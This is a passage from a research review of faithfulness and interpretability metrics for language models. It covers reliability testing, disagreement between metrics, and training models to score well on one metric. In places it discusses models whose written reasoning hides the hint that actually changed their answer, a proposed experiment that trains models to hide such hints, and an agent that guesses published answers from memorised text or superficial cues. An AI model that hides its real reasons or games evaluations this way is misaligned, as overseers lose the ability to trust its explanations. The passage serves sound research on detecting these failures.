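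However, some of the published descriptions were doubtful. One study had described an attention head, a part that moves information between words, as attending to the previous word. On 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks for not matching the published description. Claude also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from superficial cues without learning anything from the experiments. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need experts, based on whether parts of the network with the same description are interchangeable.

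Benchmarks in which people label steps of a chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful would have a similar problem, because a person can judge whether a step is true and whether the answer follows from it, but the model may have reached the answer some other way. Editing a model gives more reliable ground truth, as long as someone checks that the edit worked.

### Reliability and validity

Li and colleagues tested metrics for concepts with the methods psychologists have long used to evaluate tests of things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. A metric is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

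They checked reliability by scoring the same concepts twice and correlating the results, and by comparing scores across ten batches of text. The second check uses a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If $X_j$ is a concept's score on batch $j$ of $J$, and $X_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of its scores, then

$$\alpha=\frac{J}{J-1}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X_{\text{all}})-\sum_j\operatorname{Var}(X_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_{\text{all}})},$$

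where each variance is taken over the concepts. With two batches that each have a variance of 1, identical scores give a total variance of 4 and an alpha of 2 × (4 − 2)/4 = 1. Unrelated scores give a total variance of 2 and an alpha of 0. The usual minimum for both checks is 0.9.

Four metrics performed poorly. The simulation score, in which a language model predicts activations from a label, varied too much when the researchers repeated it on the same concepts. This is compatible with Chanin's finding that a label score was highly repeatable, since averaging over many features cancels much of the noise in individual ones. A faithfulness metric, which adds a tiny amount of a concept to the activations and measures the change in the model's training loss, varied too much between batches. The other two metrics used how often a concept's words occur together to measure readability, meaning how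 easily people can understand the concept.

Li and colleagues tested validity by checking whether metrics of the same quality agree with one another but not with metrics of other qualities. The remaining faithfulness metrics had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another and between 0.0 and 0.3 with the readability metrics. They also tested the readability metrics more directly, against three people's ratings of the concepts. The best automatic metric, which measures how similar in meaning the words are that most activate a concept, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with those ratings. The simulation score, which cost about a dollar per concept, had a rank correlation of 0.67.

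Nobody can rate faithfulness in this way, so the case for the faithfulness metrics rests on the 0.5 agreement between them. This is weak support, because all these metrics change an activation and measure the effect on the output, and they may agree because they share this procedure. Li and colleagues found that metrics agreed more when they made the same kind of change or measured the output in the same way.

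A reliable metric can still be systematically wrong. In the hypothetical hiring model whose education direction also encoded experience, removing "education" would give the same wrong result every time. Spoiling good labels, as Oikarinen and colleagues do, is a better check on validity because it shows whether a metric detects a known fault.

### How often metrics disagree

Dhaini and colleagues used two faithfulness metrics to choose examples for prompts, and also counted how often the metrics gave opposite results for the same explanation. Across six datasets and four models, the metrics disagreed on an average of 50.4% of explanations (range 36% to 67%), about as often as two coin tosses would. This is more striking because the metrics overlap. One is the editing test, and the other averages three tests, including one that is almost the same.

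The rate probably exaggerates the conflict, however. The three-part metric gives a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers called an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset and model. If a quarter of explanations count as faithful under one metric and three quarters under another, the metrics must disagree on at least half, even if they rank the explanations identically. On maths problems, at least 63% of Mistral-7B's explanations counted as faithful under the three-part metric, rather than about a quarter, presumably because many scores tied at the cut-off.

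Differences in strictness explain part of the pattern. Over the four models, 477 explanations of maths answers passed only the three-part metric and 40 passed only the editing test. For questions about causes in short stories, 127 passed only the three-part metric and 279 passed only the editing test. It would be more informative to check whether explanations that pass the editing test tend to score higher on the three-part metric. Even so, keeping the explanations that pass one metric would give a very different set from keeping those that pass the other.

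### Training a model to score well

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether a model that improves on one metric also improves on others. Their method, FaithMATE, has four steps:

1. Have a model write several chains of thought for each question.
2. Score them with one metric, and keep the best and the worst.
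3. Train the model to imitate the best ones, or to prefer the best to the worst.
4. Score the trained model's new reasoning with all the metrics.

If $c$ is the original model's reasoning and $c'$ the reasoning of the model trained on metric $f_i$, the transfer to metric $f_j$ is

$$\delta(f_i,f_j)=f_j(c')-f_j(c).$$

One study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a set of science questions and a set of logic questions. Among the four tests that alter a chain of thought, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. We would expect about 36 if the metrics had nothing in common, so gains on one test transfer to others to some extent, but not reliably.

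The clearest conflict was between the adding-mistakes and paraphrasing tests. Training on adding mistakes made paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because the paraphrasing test requires the answer to stay the same when the text changes, while the other three tests require it to change. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its reasoning will improve on those three tests and may get worse on paraphrasing. Combining separately trained models had a similar effect. Adding together the weight changes from training Llama-3.1-8B on early answering and on filler tokens raised its early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, but moved its paraphrasing score, which should be 0, from −0.02 to −0.04.

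Gains transferred better with the unlearning metric, which removes the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights. Training on this metric improved scores on the other metrics in 47 of 55 cases, and training on the other metrics improved unlearning scores in 40 of 48. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend unlearning as the training target.

This doesn't show that the metrics measure the same thing, because training may have improved the reasoning in a general way that raises every score. Accuracy on the science questions rose by about 6 to 8 points on average. In one example, before training, Qwen chose a spa trip as the best way to improve health, but wrote that a spa trip might not do much for health. After training, it made the same choice and connected it to the given fact that rest is healthy. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gains shared by several metrics to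 reasoning that better matches the answer, as in this example. They also state that they tested how far the metrics agree under training, not whether any is valid.

### Faulty metrics or several properties

These results could mean that some of the metrics are bad. The test that deletes a single top word is too coarse to compare most explanations, and the filler-token test scored the right explanation higher for one model and the wrong one higher for another. The results could also mean that "faithfulness" covers several properties, so that good metrics can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this happens with feature attributions, and the conflict between the paraphrasing and adding-mistakes tests looks like another case.

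Existing experiments mostly can't distinguish a metric that doesn't work from one that measures a different property well. Causal Diagnosticity tests whether a metric detects that an explanation cites the wrong fact. The filler-token test was designed to measure whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, so its failure on Causal Diagnosticity shows that it detects false reasons poorly, but it might still measure dependence well. The self-consistency objection raises the same issue, because a metric can measure consistency well without measuring faithfulness.

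A better experiment would separately vary whether a model's written reasoning mentions a misleading hint and whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Researchers could build four versions of a model that answers questions containing such a hint, training two to mention the hint and two to hide it. To remove the dependence, they could block one version in each pair from reading its own reasoning when it answers.

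| Version | Mentions the hint that changed its answer | Answer depends on the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | no |

A hint test should score A and B above C and D, while a filler-token test should score A and C above B and D. If both succeed, they disagree about B and C because they measure different properties. If the filler-token test does not distinguish A from B, it is a bad test of the property it was designed to measure, however faithfulness is defined.

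The researchers would also need to measure each metric's reliability, as Li and colleagues did, because noise alone can make two metrics of the same property disagree. If repeated measurements with each metric correlate at only 0.6, and their errors are independent, the expected correlation between the two metrics is at most 0.6, even if they measure the same property.
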